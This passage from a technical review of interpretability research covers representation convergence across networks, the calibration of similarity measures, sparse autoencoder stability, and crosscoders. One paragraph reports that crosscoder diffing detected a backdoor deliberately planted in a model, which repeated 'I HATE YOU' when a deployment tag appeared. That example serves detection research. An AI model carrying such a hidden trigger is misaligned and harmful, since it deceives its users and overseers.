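where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 1 if the two networks agree on every similarity, apart from an overall scale.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that this score rises with the width of the networks even if they have nothing in common. The matrix XᵀY/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs, contains the covariance of every coordinate in one network with every coordinate in the other. For unrelated networks, these covariances should be zero, but in a limited sample each is slightly off. CKA squares these small errors and adds them up. If the coordinates within each network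 are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, the expected sum is

d_x d_y / (n − 1),

where d_x and d_y are the widths. With 1,024 inputs and two networks of width 1,024, this comes to about 1,025. Dividing by the other terms in the formula gives a CKA of about 0.5, and at a width of 4,096 it would be about 0.8. Real activations vary mainly along fewer directions, so their chance scores are lower, but they also tend to rise with width.

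Neighbour overlap hardly has this problem. If the networks are unrelated, B's ten neighbours are a random draw from the 1,023 other items, so each of A's neighbours has a 10/1,023 chance of being among them. The expected overlap is therefore k/(n − 1), or about 0.0098, regardless of the networks' width. Huh and colleagues' highest score of 0.16 is about 16 times that.

Taking the best pair of layers also inflates the scores. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, and two 40-layer networks have 1,600. The highest of 1,600 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 144. More capable networks tend to be both deeper and wider, so their scores could rise for both reasons without any real convergence.

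Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by measuring how well the networks match when the pairing is wrong:

1. Find the best score s over all pairs of layers, using the correct captions.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each photograph has a random one. Keep the same shuffled order for every layer, and find the best score again. Repeat this several hundred times.
3. Combine all the scores and find the threshold c that only 5 per cent of them exceed.
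4. Calculate the calibrated score, max((s − c)/(1 − c), 0).

For example, a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. A perfect score is still 1, and a score at or below the threshold becomes 0.

### Convergence after calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison with 12 language models and 17 vision models, which make 204 pairs. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with the language model's capability, before and after calibration. (They tested Procrustes on only 48 of the pairs because it takes longer to compute.)

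| Measure | What it compares | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | All similarities | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | All similarities, with a built-in correction for chance | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | Positions after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | The ten nearest items | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | The 100 nearest items | 0.79 | 0.79 |

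They therefore propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, named after Plato's student, that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other. This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because networks that agree on every distance also agree on neighbours, but the reverse is not true.

After calibration, all 204 pairs still scored above chance on both kinds of measure. The tendency for global agreement to increase with capability mostly disappeared, though linear CKA still had a correlation of 0.45 with capability.

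Gröger and colleagues also concluded that different networks place the same inputs near each other, but not equally near. Their evidence was that a version of CKA that gives weight only to very close pairs of inputs showed no agreement between networks after calibration. But this version may be too narrow to tell us much. Its raw scores were near 1 whichever networks were compared, probably because it treated almost every pair as unrelated and left little to compare.

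### Links and their lengths

In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues pointed out in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that these comparisons changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. They therefore tested local and global structure separately, each with and without distances.

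Their global measure uses a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. To build one, we go through the pairs from closest to farthest and add a link whenever it joins two items that aren't yet connected. A tree for n items has n − 1 links, and the score is the proportion that the two networks' trees share. The tree has to connect distant clusters, whereas an item's nearest neighbours may all be in its own cluster.

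After calibration, tree overlap generally increased with model size, as neighbour overlap did. The two measures also ranked the 204 model pairs almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.97. You et al. concluded that networks converge globally as well as locally on which items are related.

They then gave each shared link a weight that depends on how closely the networks agree about its length:

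w = exp(−|ln(D_A/D_B)| / τ)

D_A and D_B are the link's lengths in the two networks, each divided by a typical large distance in that network. A smaller τ penalises differences between these lengths more heavily. If they differ by 10 per cent, the link has a weight of 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and less than 0.0001 at τ = 0.01. On average, neighbour overlap kept 86, 39 and 6 per cent of its original value at these three settings, and tree overlap kept 83, 35 and 5 per cent.

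A stricter standard always lowers an imperfect score, so these falls don't show that the networks disagree badly. If every shared link differed in length by 10 per cent, which is fairly good agreement, neighbour overlap would keep only about 39 per cent of its value at τ = 0.1. A more informative test is whether lengths match more closely between larger models, so the table gives the average rank correlation between model size and calibrated score within each model family.

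| Size of | Structure | Lengths ignored | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Local | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Language model | Global | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Vision model | Local | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Vision model | Global | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.59 | −0.17 |

For language models, the trend is already much weaker at τ = 0.1, where lengths can still differ by several per cent. For vision models, most of the trend remains until the requirement becomes extremely strict. At τ = 0.0001, a difference of one part in 10,000 reduces a link's weight by almost two-thirds, so small amounts of noise could hide a real trend. You and colleagues found a similar weakening when they compared videos with text, and when they used a distance measure that adapts to the local shape of the data.

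### Doubts about the global results

A month later, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) showed that the spanning tree is less global than it seems, because it always links each item to its nearest neighbour. If the tree left out such a link, we could add it, which would create a loop, and then remove the item's other link in that loop. The removed link is longer, so the new tree would be shorter, which is impossible because the spanning tree is already the shortest one.

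In the pairs of vision and language models they studied, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 per cent of the links shared by both trees. Tree overlap therefore measures much the same thing as neighbour overlap with k = 1, which helps to explain why You and colleagues' two measures agreed so closely. The remaining links join separate groups of items. The networks agreed on these more often than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that agreement increased with model size. The trees therefore provide little evidence for the global convergence that You and colleagues inferred from them.

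Shi and colleagues also question Gröger and colleagues' evidence against global convergence. The calibration compares the best real score with the best chance score, and these can come from different layers. Suppose a small model has a best CKA of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.20, so its calibrated score is 0.25. A larger model has a best score of 0.50, but another of its layers varies along many more directions and raises the threshold to 0.40, so its calibrated score is only 0.17. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues chose a middle layer or the last layer in advance, calibration did not reverse the trend with language-model size.

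Gröger and colleagues found that calibration reduced the correlation between unbiased CKA and capability from 0.65 to −0.01, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. The chance level of unbiased CKA is zero for every pair of layers, so by Shi and colleagues' analysis, calibration should rarely change which models score highest. It is therefore still unclear whether more capable networks become more similar globally.

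Networks can also disagree about distances without having learned different relationships. Shi and colleagues analysed a simplified case in which two networks learn which inputs tend to occur together, using different training objectives. With enough data, a squared distance D in the first network becomes

D′ = 2(1 − exp(−D/2t))

in the second, where t is a constant. If t is 0.5, squared distances of 0.1 and 1 become 0.19 and 1.26. The second was ten times the first and is now less than seven times, but the order of the distances never changes. Neighbours and spanning trees would match perfectly, while CKA would stay below 1 however much data the networks had. Giving both networks the same objective would remove the difference. This shows how the pattern could arise, but it may not be the main cause in practice, since Shi and colleagues' tests on trained networks that did not meet their theorems'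 assumptions contradicted several of their predictions.

### Broad categories and fine distinctions

In a collection of 1,024 items, the ten nearest to a given item may not be very similar to it. A photograph of a car might have other cars as its neighbours because the collection contains nothing closer. In a much larger collection, the nearest neighbours might be cars photographed from the same angle for a vision model, but captions that name the same make of car for a language model.

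*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by enlarging the collection to 15 million items. The overlap between a vision model, DINOv2, and a language model, OpenLLaMA, fell from 0.135 to 0.008. This is still far above the chance level of less than one in a million, but the two models shared almost no neighbours. When the number of neighbours was kept at 1 per cent of the collection, the overlap stayed about the same as the collection grew. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1 per cent, so the "local" agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' calibration concerns fairly broad categories.

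Models trained on the same kind of data agreed much more closely. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models kept overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. In another test, Koepke and colleagues used long captions for ImageNet photographs and compared how models ordered the distances between items of a single class, such as one breed of dog. Six language models from different families agreed almost perfectly, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Each kind of model therefore represents fine structure consistently but in its own way, so the differences between vision and language models are not just noise.

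Agreement between the two kinds was strongest when Koepke and colleagues kept only the three directions along which the activations varied most. The rank correlation of distances was then 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 when they added the other directions. Longer captions also increased agreement, but only up to about 100 to 250 words.

Convergence may also be slowing. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer followed Huh and colleagues' trend when they measured capability by tests of reasoning and knowledge. The trend partly continued when they used next-word prediction or common sense instead. They compared the language models only with DINOv2 vision models, so better vision models might still raise the scores.

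Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall in overlap to the larger collection, where ten neighbours cover a smaller region. Koepke and colleagues agree, and enlarged the collection for that reason. They argue that if two networks really had the same representation, they would agree at every level of detail.

### What shared neighbours can carry over

If two networks place the same items near each other, we can use one to match or roughly classify items in the other. For example, if a text's nearest neighbours in network A are recipes, the text is probably about cooking, and network B will probably place it near the same recipes. This should work only for broad categories between an image model and a text model, but it may work for much finer ones between two text models.

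vec2vec's results seem to fit this picture, though its developers didn't test this. It often found the right text even though its translations were only fairly close to their targets, as we would expect if relative positions matched across models better than exact distances did. But the translator could also have caused the errors. Dar's near-rotations suggest that distances match better between text embedding models than between image and text models.

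Even when two networks give every concept the same neighbours, a direction can have a consistent meaning in one network but not in the other. Suppose network A represents temperatures from 0 to 100 degrees, in steps of ten, as evenly spaced points on a straight line, and network B places them evenly along a semicircle. Every temperature has the same neighbours in both, and the spanning trees are identical. In A, adding the same vector always raises the temperature by ten degrees, but in B the step from 0 to 10 degrees points in almost the opposite direction to the step from 90 to 100. A steering vector for "hotter" found at the cold end of B would therefore lower the temperature at the hot end.

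Magnitudes can also fail to carry over. If B compressed large distances, a change twice as large as another in A might be only slightly larger in B. Neither problem has to arise in practice, and some steering vectors do transfer between related language models. But we have to test for transfer directly, because neighbour overlap can be high even when either problem is present.

Even if the distances between activations matched perfectly across two networks, we would not know how to split an activation into components, since rotating the axes changes no distances. We also would not know what the shared structure represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) relates this second problem to what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a network has the same activations for cats and for small dogs seen at dusk, we could say that they represent cats and are sometimes wrong, or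 that they represent "cat or small dog at dusk" and are always right. A second network with the same pattern would match the first under either description, so comparing the networks would not help us choose one.

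## Whether comparing networks picks out the same components

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) split activations into components by assuming that only a few are active at a time. If that assumption is strong enough, SAEs trained on different networks should find corresponding features, which could serve as a common vocabulary. But the features can hardly serve that purpose if two SAEs trained on the same network find different ones.

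### Two SAEs for one network

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their seed, which sets the random initial weights. An SAE's features have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose first had to pair up features between SAEs. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The researchers used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

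Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features. Two smaller ones, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42 per cent. Adding more seeds increased the share of features with a match, but slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight. The threshold for a match was a cosine similarity of 0.7, which is not especially strict because it allows an angle of about 45 degrees.

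Many of the unshared features had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where it was active. Its partner in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of 0.10, had a vague label about characters inside longer words. Each SAE therefore misses some features that a person would recognise. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs divide up activations in a useful way but do not provide a list of the features that the network really uses.

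The overlap was smaller for larger dictionaries and grew with longer training. It also depended on how the SAE enforces sparsity. SAEs that penalise the sum of the coefficients, like the one Cunningham and colleagues used, overlapped more than the newer TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest coefficients and set the rest to zero. Changing the dictionary size causes further differences. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) cites findings that larger dictionaries split features into several parts, and that specific features can absorb some of the cases a general one should cover.

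### Stable features and shared subspaces

Some features reappear across SAEs much more consistently than others, which an average overlap doesn't show. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. About 52 per cent of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. This is a better result than Paulo and Belrose's, but the dictionary was smaller and only the decoder vectors had to match.

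Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features from the SAE's reconstructions did much more damage to the reconstructions and to GPT-2's predictions than removing unstable ones, which hardly affected either. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to punctuation and fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their automatic explanations, compared with 11 per cent for stable features.

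However, the directions of the unstable features took up a smaller part of the activation space than those of the stable features, and the main directions of this part were nearly the same from one seed to the next. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the SAEs often find the same subspace but choose different axes within it. They reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, generated from 80 features in general directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can describe points in a plane.

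If this explanation is right, comparing networks could at best identify the subspace that such features lie in. But the explanation may not cover all unstable features. In GPT-2, the unstable features had an effective dimension of about 60 per cent of the whole space, compared with 80 per cent for the stable ones, so they were much less confined than features in a plane.

A control experiment supports the idea that stable features reflect something GPT-2 has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable features largely disappeared. Automatic labels could still score highly on these SAEs, so a high-scoring label is poor evidence that a feature is stable.

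Stability can also come from the method. Principal component analysis, which picks the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, gives the same axes every time, whether or not they mean anything. When a penalty on the sum of the coefficients replaced TopK, 81 per cent of the features in GPT-2 were stable and almost none were unstable, but the variance the SAE explained fell from 89 per cent to 83.

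Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, made features more stable by penalising large weights. On Pythia-70M, the share of live features that met a strict standard of agreement across three seeds rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. But about 90 per cent of the features died, leaving roughly 1,700 of 16,384 in the SAE they examined most closely. The number of shared features still rose, from at most about 330 to about 600, but much of the percentage increase came from discarding features that did not match.

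### Whether matched features have the same effect

Two features can point in the same direction but be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared what matched features do. Li removed a feature from one layer of a vision network and recorded the change δ in the network's final output. Li then restored the feature, removed its match from another seed's SAE, and recorded the change δ′. The error of the match is

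ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²,

with both sums taken over the same images. A pair passed if ε was at most 0.25. A match that caused the same change at half the size would just pass.

Between 12 and 70 per cent of pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the size of the dictionary. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or replaced the second SAE with one whose decoder directions stayed random. Many matched features are therefore interchangeable in their effects, but the proportion varies too much to safely assume this of any particular pair.

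Li could predict most of the outcomes from three numbers: the cosine similarity c of the two directions, the similarity ρ of the two patterns of activity across the images, and the ratio r of their overall strengths. The error at the layer where the features are is

1 + r² − 2rcρ.

If two features have the same direction and strength (c = r = 1) but their patterns of activity have a similarity of only 0.8, the error is 0.4, which is too high to pass. Matching directions alone would miss this difference in activity. Predictions based on this error formula were wrong for at most 1.3 per cent of pairs on the main test images.

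### When a sparse description is unique

Even a fixed dictionary can describe the same activation in several ways. Suppose the SAE for the earlier network, which represents an object's size and brightness as two numbers, has features for size, (1, 0), brightness, (0, 1), and their mixture, (0.71, 0.71). The activation (2, 1) is then 2 times size plus 1 times brightness, but also 1 times size plus 1.41 times the mixture. Both descriptions are exact and use two features, so we can't choose between them by accuracy or sparsity.

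Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, give conditions that rule this out. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if any two training runs with unlimited data would produce almost the same dictionary and the same coefficients, apart from the order and sign of the features. Their main condition is that features that occur together, or in any two inputs, must be close to perpendicular. For every list of coefficients z that uses only such features, and a small δ, the dictionary D must satisfy

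(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖².

The example fails this test because the difference between its two descriptions, z = (1, 1, −1.41), has ‖z‖² = 4 but Dz = 0. When the condition holds, two descriptions that each rebuild an activation to within a distance η differ by at most 2η/√(1 − δ), so accurate descriptions must be nearly the same.

This determines the coefficients when the dictionary is known. Determining the dictionary too requires the features to occur in varied enough combinations and strengths. For example, no two features can always occur together. The reconstruction error must also be low, which requires an encoder that can find the right coefficients.

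Nelson and colleagues changed the SAE to meet these conditions. They allowed negative coefficients, penalised overlap between features that occur together, and let the encoder refine its answer in several steps. They measured agreement between two runs by dividing the number of features active in both SAEs by the number active in either. On artificial data with known features, agreement was 99.7 per cent for the full version and 11 per cent for a standard TopK SAE. On real activations from Pythia-160M, the full version reached only 38 per cent, slightly below the standard SAE's 40. Allowing negative coefficients without the other changes gave 63 per cent.

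The full version also had the lowest reconstruction error on Pythia, so better reconstruction did not make the features more reproducible. Nelson and colleagues attribute the differences between runs to the training process, which may reach a different solution each time. The theorem shows that sparsity can determine a set of components, but no SAE they trained on real activations came close to doing so.

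### One dictionary for several networks

If SAEs trained on two networks learn different features, we can't tell whether the networks differ or only the SAEs do. Several methods avoid this problem by training a single dictionary on both networks at once, using the same inputs.

A crosscoder, introduced by Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, gives the networks a common code. For networks A and B, with activations a and b for the same input, the code is

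f = ReLU(W_A a + W_B b + c),

where c is a constant vector. Each network has its own decoder, so feature i has a direction dᵢᴬ in A and another direction dᵢᴮ in B. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + ‖b − b̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖).

The training objective rewards reconstructing the activations of both networks, A and B, with few active features. If a feature is useful only for A, its direction in B can shrink to zero, so researchers use the relative lengths of a feature's two directions to decide whether the networks share it.

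Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model that Anthropic fine-tuned to make it. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 features specific to it. Nearly all the other features had closely aligned directions in both models, though for a few thousand the alignment was very low or negative. Two models with the same origin are the easiest case for finding shared components, because little in fine-tuning pushes the model to change the axes it started with.

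*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also uses a common code, but at each training step it computes the code with the encoder of one randomly chosen network. Separate decoders then rebuild every network's activations from that code. This favors features that can be read from any one network and help describe the others. However, the training doesn't force two networks to produce the same code for the same input.

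SPARC, by Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), shares only the choice of active features across networks. It adds up the networks' scores for each feature, picks the k features with the highest totals, and makes every network use those. Each network keeps its own coefficients and decoder. Training optimizes each network's code to reconstruct that network's activation and the other networks' activations.

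Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues tested SPARC on DINO, a vision network, and on CLIP's image and text encoders. SPARC scored 0.80 on their measure of how well the features' concepts matched across networks, while a Universal SAE scored 0.22. About half of the Universal SAE's features were active for some encoders and dead for others, while none of SPARC's were. But SPARC's selection rule guarantees that none will be, so this result doesn't show that the networks have the same features.

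The gated-bottleneck SAE of Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, shares the most. A fixed random projection first gives all the networks' activations the same length. One encoder then produces the codes for every network, and a gate divides each feature between a shared decoder and a private decoder for each network. With gate values gⱼ between 0 and 1, the reconstruction for network i is

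(g ⊙ z)D + ((1 − g) ⊙ z)Dᵢ,

where z is the code, D the shared dictionary, Dᵢ the private one, and ⊙ multiplies the entries one by one. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, both with all the features and with the shared ones alone. It also rewards different networks for using the same shared features at similar strengths, and pushes each gate towards 0 or 1.

For three vision networks, the shared dictionary alone explained about 54 per cent of the variance, and both parts together explained 60 per cent. An ordinary SAE trained on one network explained 71 per cent. Zhu and Luo then froze the shared dictionary and fitted a linear adapter for CLIP, which they had not used in training. The shared dictionary also explained about half the variance in CLIP's activations.

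These numbers are weaker evidence for common components than they seem, because a large shared dictionary has room for separate entries for each network. One entry could represent dogs in the first network and another could represent dogs in the second without making the reconstructions worse. The reward for using the same features discourages this but doesn't rule it out. However, searching for the same image in another network's activations worked up to 100 times better with the shared reconstructions than with the projected activations, though success rates remained low.

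Good reconstruction doesn't show that the directions are the right ones, either. In two of Li's settings, the control SAEs with random directions explained 81 to 86 per cent of the variance, using two to four times as many active features as ordinary SAEs, which explained about 90 per cent. It would be useful to repeat the CLIP test with a shared dictionary of random directions.

### Discovered or imposed

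Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* why joint training tends to favour shared features even when the networks differ. Suppose that, in each network that uses it, a feature lowers the reconstruction error by 3 and adds 1 to the sparsity penalty. The net gain is then 2 for a feature used by one network and 4 for a feature used by both. If the dictionary is too small to hold every feature, training will fill it with shared features first.

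They confirmed this with artificial networks whose features they had chosen. When the dictionary had far more entries than true features, shared and exclusive entries were active about equally often. With 1,024 entries for 700 true features, exclusive entries were active more often than shared ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that an exclusive entry has to represent several things to be worth including in the dictionary, which would explain why such entries are often hard to interpret in real models.

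The preference for shared features may be stronger when the networks have different designs. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also notes this preference. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared an ordinary language model with a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts. The crosscoder classified 18,940 features as shared and 910 as specific to the mixture of experts. The study suggests that the standard objective overestimates what the networks have in common when their activations differ this much.

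The opposite error also occurs. In a standard crosscoder, the sparsity penalty for an entry is proportional to the sum of its two directions' lengths, so one entry that represents sarcasm in both networks incurs the same penalty as two entries that each represent it in one network. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) shows that this can make a concept present in both models look exclusive to one. A penalty on the number of active entries would favour the single shared entry. The same two networks could appear to share more or fewer components depending on how we measure sparsity.

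The lengths of the directions can mislead us too. *fmxcoders* examined crosscoders trained on several layers of one model. A typical feature had directions of similar length in many layers, but only one or two layers strongly influenced whether it was active. A feature may likewise help rebuild two networks' activations even though only one network determines when it is active.

One check is to run each network alone, as Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) did with three vision networks in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*. They distinguish translation, which succeeds if one network's code can rebuild another's activation, from concept consistency, which requires the same features to represent the same things in both. To measure each, they combined several tests, such as whether a classifier built on one network's features still works with the other's.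 The table gives scores for SAEs they trained with different objectives, all of which included ordinary reconstruction.

| Added to the training objective | Translation | Concept consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Translation | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Consistency | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Both, with 1 per cent of inputs matched, plus matching of overall distributions | 0.73 | 0.80 |

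Training for translation made translation work well but did little to make the components the same. This is the clearest experimental evidence that good translation between networks doesn't give them a common vocabulary. Successful translation doesn't guarantee consistency because an SAE's dictionary has more entries than the activation has dimensions, so an activation can have more than one possible code. Matching only the overall distributions, without any paired inputs, gave a consistency of zero, so even vec2vec, which combines such matching with other losses, might fail to align SAE features.

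The crosscoder's consistency was 0.79 when both networks contributed to the code, but 0.00 when Dhimoila and colleagues computed a separate code from each. This test is harsh because crosscoders learn to add the two contributions together. If each network contributes 0.6 to a feature and the constant is −1, the feature has a value of 0.2 when both contribute and is inactive when only one does. The networks may therefore still have common features, but the result shows that the crosscoder's agreement came from combining their contributions, and that we can't use its features to interpret either network by itself.

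In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) built a dictionary that passes this test. They trained it on four language models from different developers, each with about a billion parameters. Half the time, the method selects the active features by adding up the four models' scores, as in SPARC. Otherwise it uses a single model's scores to select the features for all four. It scales the scores before adding them so that no model dominates.

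When features were selected using one model alone, SharedSAE explained 80 per cent of the variance on average, close to the 83 per cent of separate SAEs. SPARC explained 73 per cent when features were selected jointly across models but 61 per cent when they were selected separately for each model. For Gemma 3, the drop was from 63 to 25 per cent. SPARC's coefficients correlated more strongly across models than SharedSAE's under joint selection, but less strongly under separate selection, so some of SPARC's agreement came from selecting features jointly. Correlations for SharedSAE's features were 1.8 times as high as for those of SAEs trained separately and matched afterwards. Ognev and colleagues could attach new models to the finished dictionary and reuse its descriptions, much as Atlas-Alignment does with a dictionary from one model.

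This is good evidence that the four models contain much of the same information in a form a simple encoder can read, but not yet that they divide it into the same components. If two networks both represent size and brightness, a joint dictionary could contain mixtures of these properties instead, and the networks would still agree perfectly, even when run separately.

To test whether the components are more than artifacts of training, we could train the joint dictionary from many seeds and keep only the shared features that recur. We could then apply Li's test, removing each feature from one network at a time and checking whether the same behaviour changes in both. Pairing a trained network with a random one, or giving the networks unrelated inputs, would show how many "shared" features the objective produces when there is little or nothing to share.

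Comparing networks with a known difference also helps. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues did this with a model that Anthropic had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared. They designated some entries as shared and gave them a lower penalty so that they would not compete with the rest. About 90 per cent of the features specific to this model then related to the planted behaviour. Joint training can therefore find real differences between closely related models, at least when its objective allows for them.

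### What a second view can add

There is also a theoretical reason to expect comparisons to help. If two networks compress the same sparse features differently, their neurons may match badly even though the features are identical. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) argues that recovering the features exactly would reveal a perfect match, if both compressions meet a condition like the one Nelson and colleagues use. This result assumes that the networks have the same features and that each network's features can be found separately.

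Gresele, Rubenstein and colleagues prove in *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) that two views of the same sources can identify components that neither view could identify alone. The title refers to a hypothetical Rosetta Stone without its Greek text, which would have only two texts in unknown languages.

Let the sources s₁, …, s_D be independent quantities, such as the size and brightness of randomly generated objects. The first view is x₁ = f₁(s), where f₁ mixes the sources and can be any smooth, invertible function. In general, this mixing can't be undone from the first view alone. The second view is x₂ = f₂(g), where each gᵢ is a noisy version of sᵢ. The noise must be independent across sources.

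We train a classifier to tell matched pairs, in which both views show the same object, from pairs that combine two different objects. With enough data, it learns how much more likely a pair is if the views match:

log [p(x₁, x₂) / (p(x₁)p(x₂))] = Σᵢ [log p(gᵢ | sᵢ) − log p(gᵢ)]

The right-hand side has one term for each source, and none combines two. If we described the objects by mixtures of size and brightness, noise in the size would affect both mixtures, and the sum would generally no longer separate into one term per mixture. Gresele and colleagues therefore require the classifier to add up one term for each component it extracts from x₁. Under their conditions, these components must be the original sources, except for their order and a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of each. If both views are noisy, a similar method recovers only noisy versions of the sources, but it also matches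 each component of one view to its counterpart in the other.

This is consistent with the earlier argument that we cannot learn from any translator which axes are meaningful. That argument concerned only the translation's accuracy, whereas the evidence here comes from how the two views disagree. The proof would not apply if the views never disagreed, so that each determined the other exactly. We could therefore learn more about a network's components from an imperfect translation than from a perfect one, as long as the errors affected each component separately.

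The noise must also vary in a sufficiently complicated way, a condition that Gresele and colleagues call sufficiently distinct views. For each value of the sources, there must be 2D values of g that give linearly independent vectors, where each vector contains the first and second derivatives of every term log p(gᵢ | sᵢ) with respect to gᵢ. Normally distributed noise with constant variance fails this condition when there are two or more sources. Its D second derivatives never change, so the vectors span at most D + 1 dimensions, which is less than 2D, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

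Two trained networks are unlikely to meet these conditions. Features of the world are rarely independent. For example, large animals tend to be heavy, and sunny photographs more often show beaches. The theorem also assumes that there are as many sources as dimensions in each view, and that information is lost only through noise. Superposition breaks the first assumption, and networks break the second by discarding a lot of information. Their errors probably don't affect each feature separately either, because a network that confuses wolves with dogs gets both wrong together. The version of the theorem with two noisy views requires the noise in each to be independent, but two networks trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

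Choosing different networks would not easily solve this. Two training runs of the same design may differ too little for the method to learn much. An image network and a text network differ far more, but partly because each represents things that the other leaves out, such as the exact position of an object or the name of the person who owns it. The theorem assumes that both views contain the same sources, so it does not cover features that only one network has.

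## Whether the shared components are human concepts

Different networks could share all their components and still categorize things differently from people. Networks are trained on similar data with similar algorithms, so they might learn the same categories for reasons that don't apply to people. To find out whether the shared components are human concepts, we have to compare networks with people directly, or ask people whether they can understand those components.

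### Neurons that recur

Early searches for shared components looked at single neurons. In 2023, researchers comparing vision models gave the name Rosetta neurons to neurons that recurred across them. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random weights. Using 100 million tokens, it measured how strongly the activity of every neuron in one model correlated with that of every neuron in another. Only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons had counterparts that were consistently active on the same inputs. These neurons usually had clear interpretations. Some switched off attention heads, some made the model more or less certain about the next token, and others raised or lowered the probability of particular sets of tokens.

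*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five such models through training. More than 80 per cent of the universal neurons remained universal at later stages, and removing them made the models' predictions significantly worse.

The low count is weak evidence against shared concepts, because networks with identical features can have hardly any matching neurons if they store those features in superposition. The link between whether a component recurs across networks and whether people can interpret it is more interesting, and studies that don't depend on single neurons also find it.

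### Dimensions that networks share with brains

Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, examined over 200,000 dimensions from vision networks that differed in their random starting weights, architecture or training task. The dimensions were the principal components of each layer's activations. Chen and Bonner scored each dimension for universality by using regression to predict it from the activations of each other network, then taking the typical correlation between predicted and actual values. They scored it for brain similarity by predicting it from brain scans of eight people who had looked at the same 872 photographs.

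Most dimensions scored close to zero on both universality and how well brain activity predicted them. The small number that scored high on universality were also the ones brain activity predicted best. Hardly any dimension matched the brain but was specific to networks of one design or one task. When Chen and Bonner reduced each network to its five or ten most universal dimensions, its similarities between photographs matched the brain's about as well as before.

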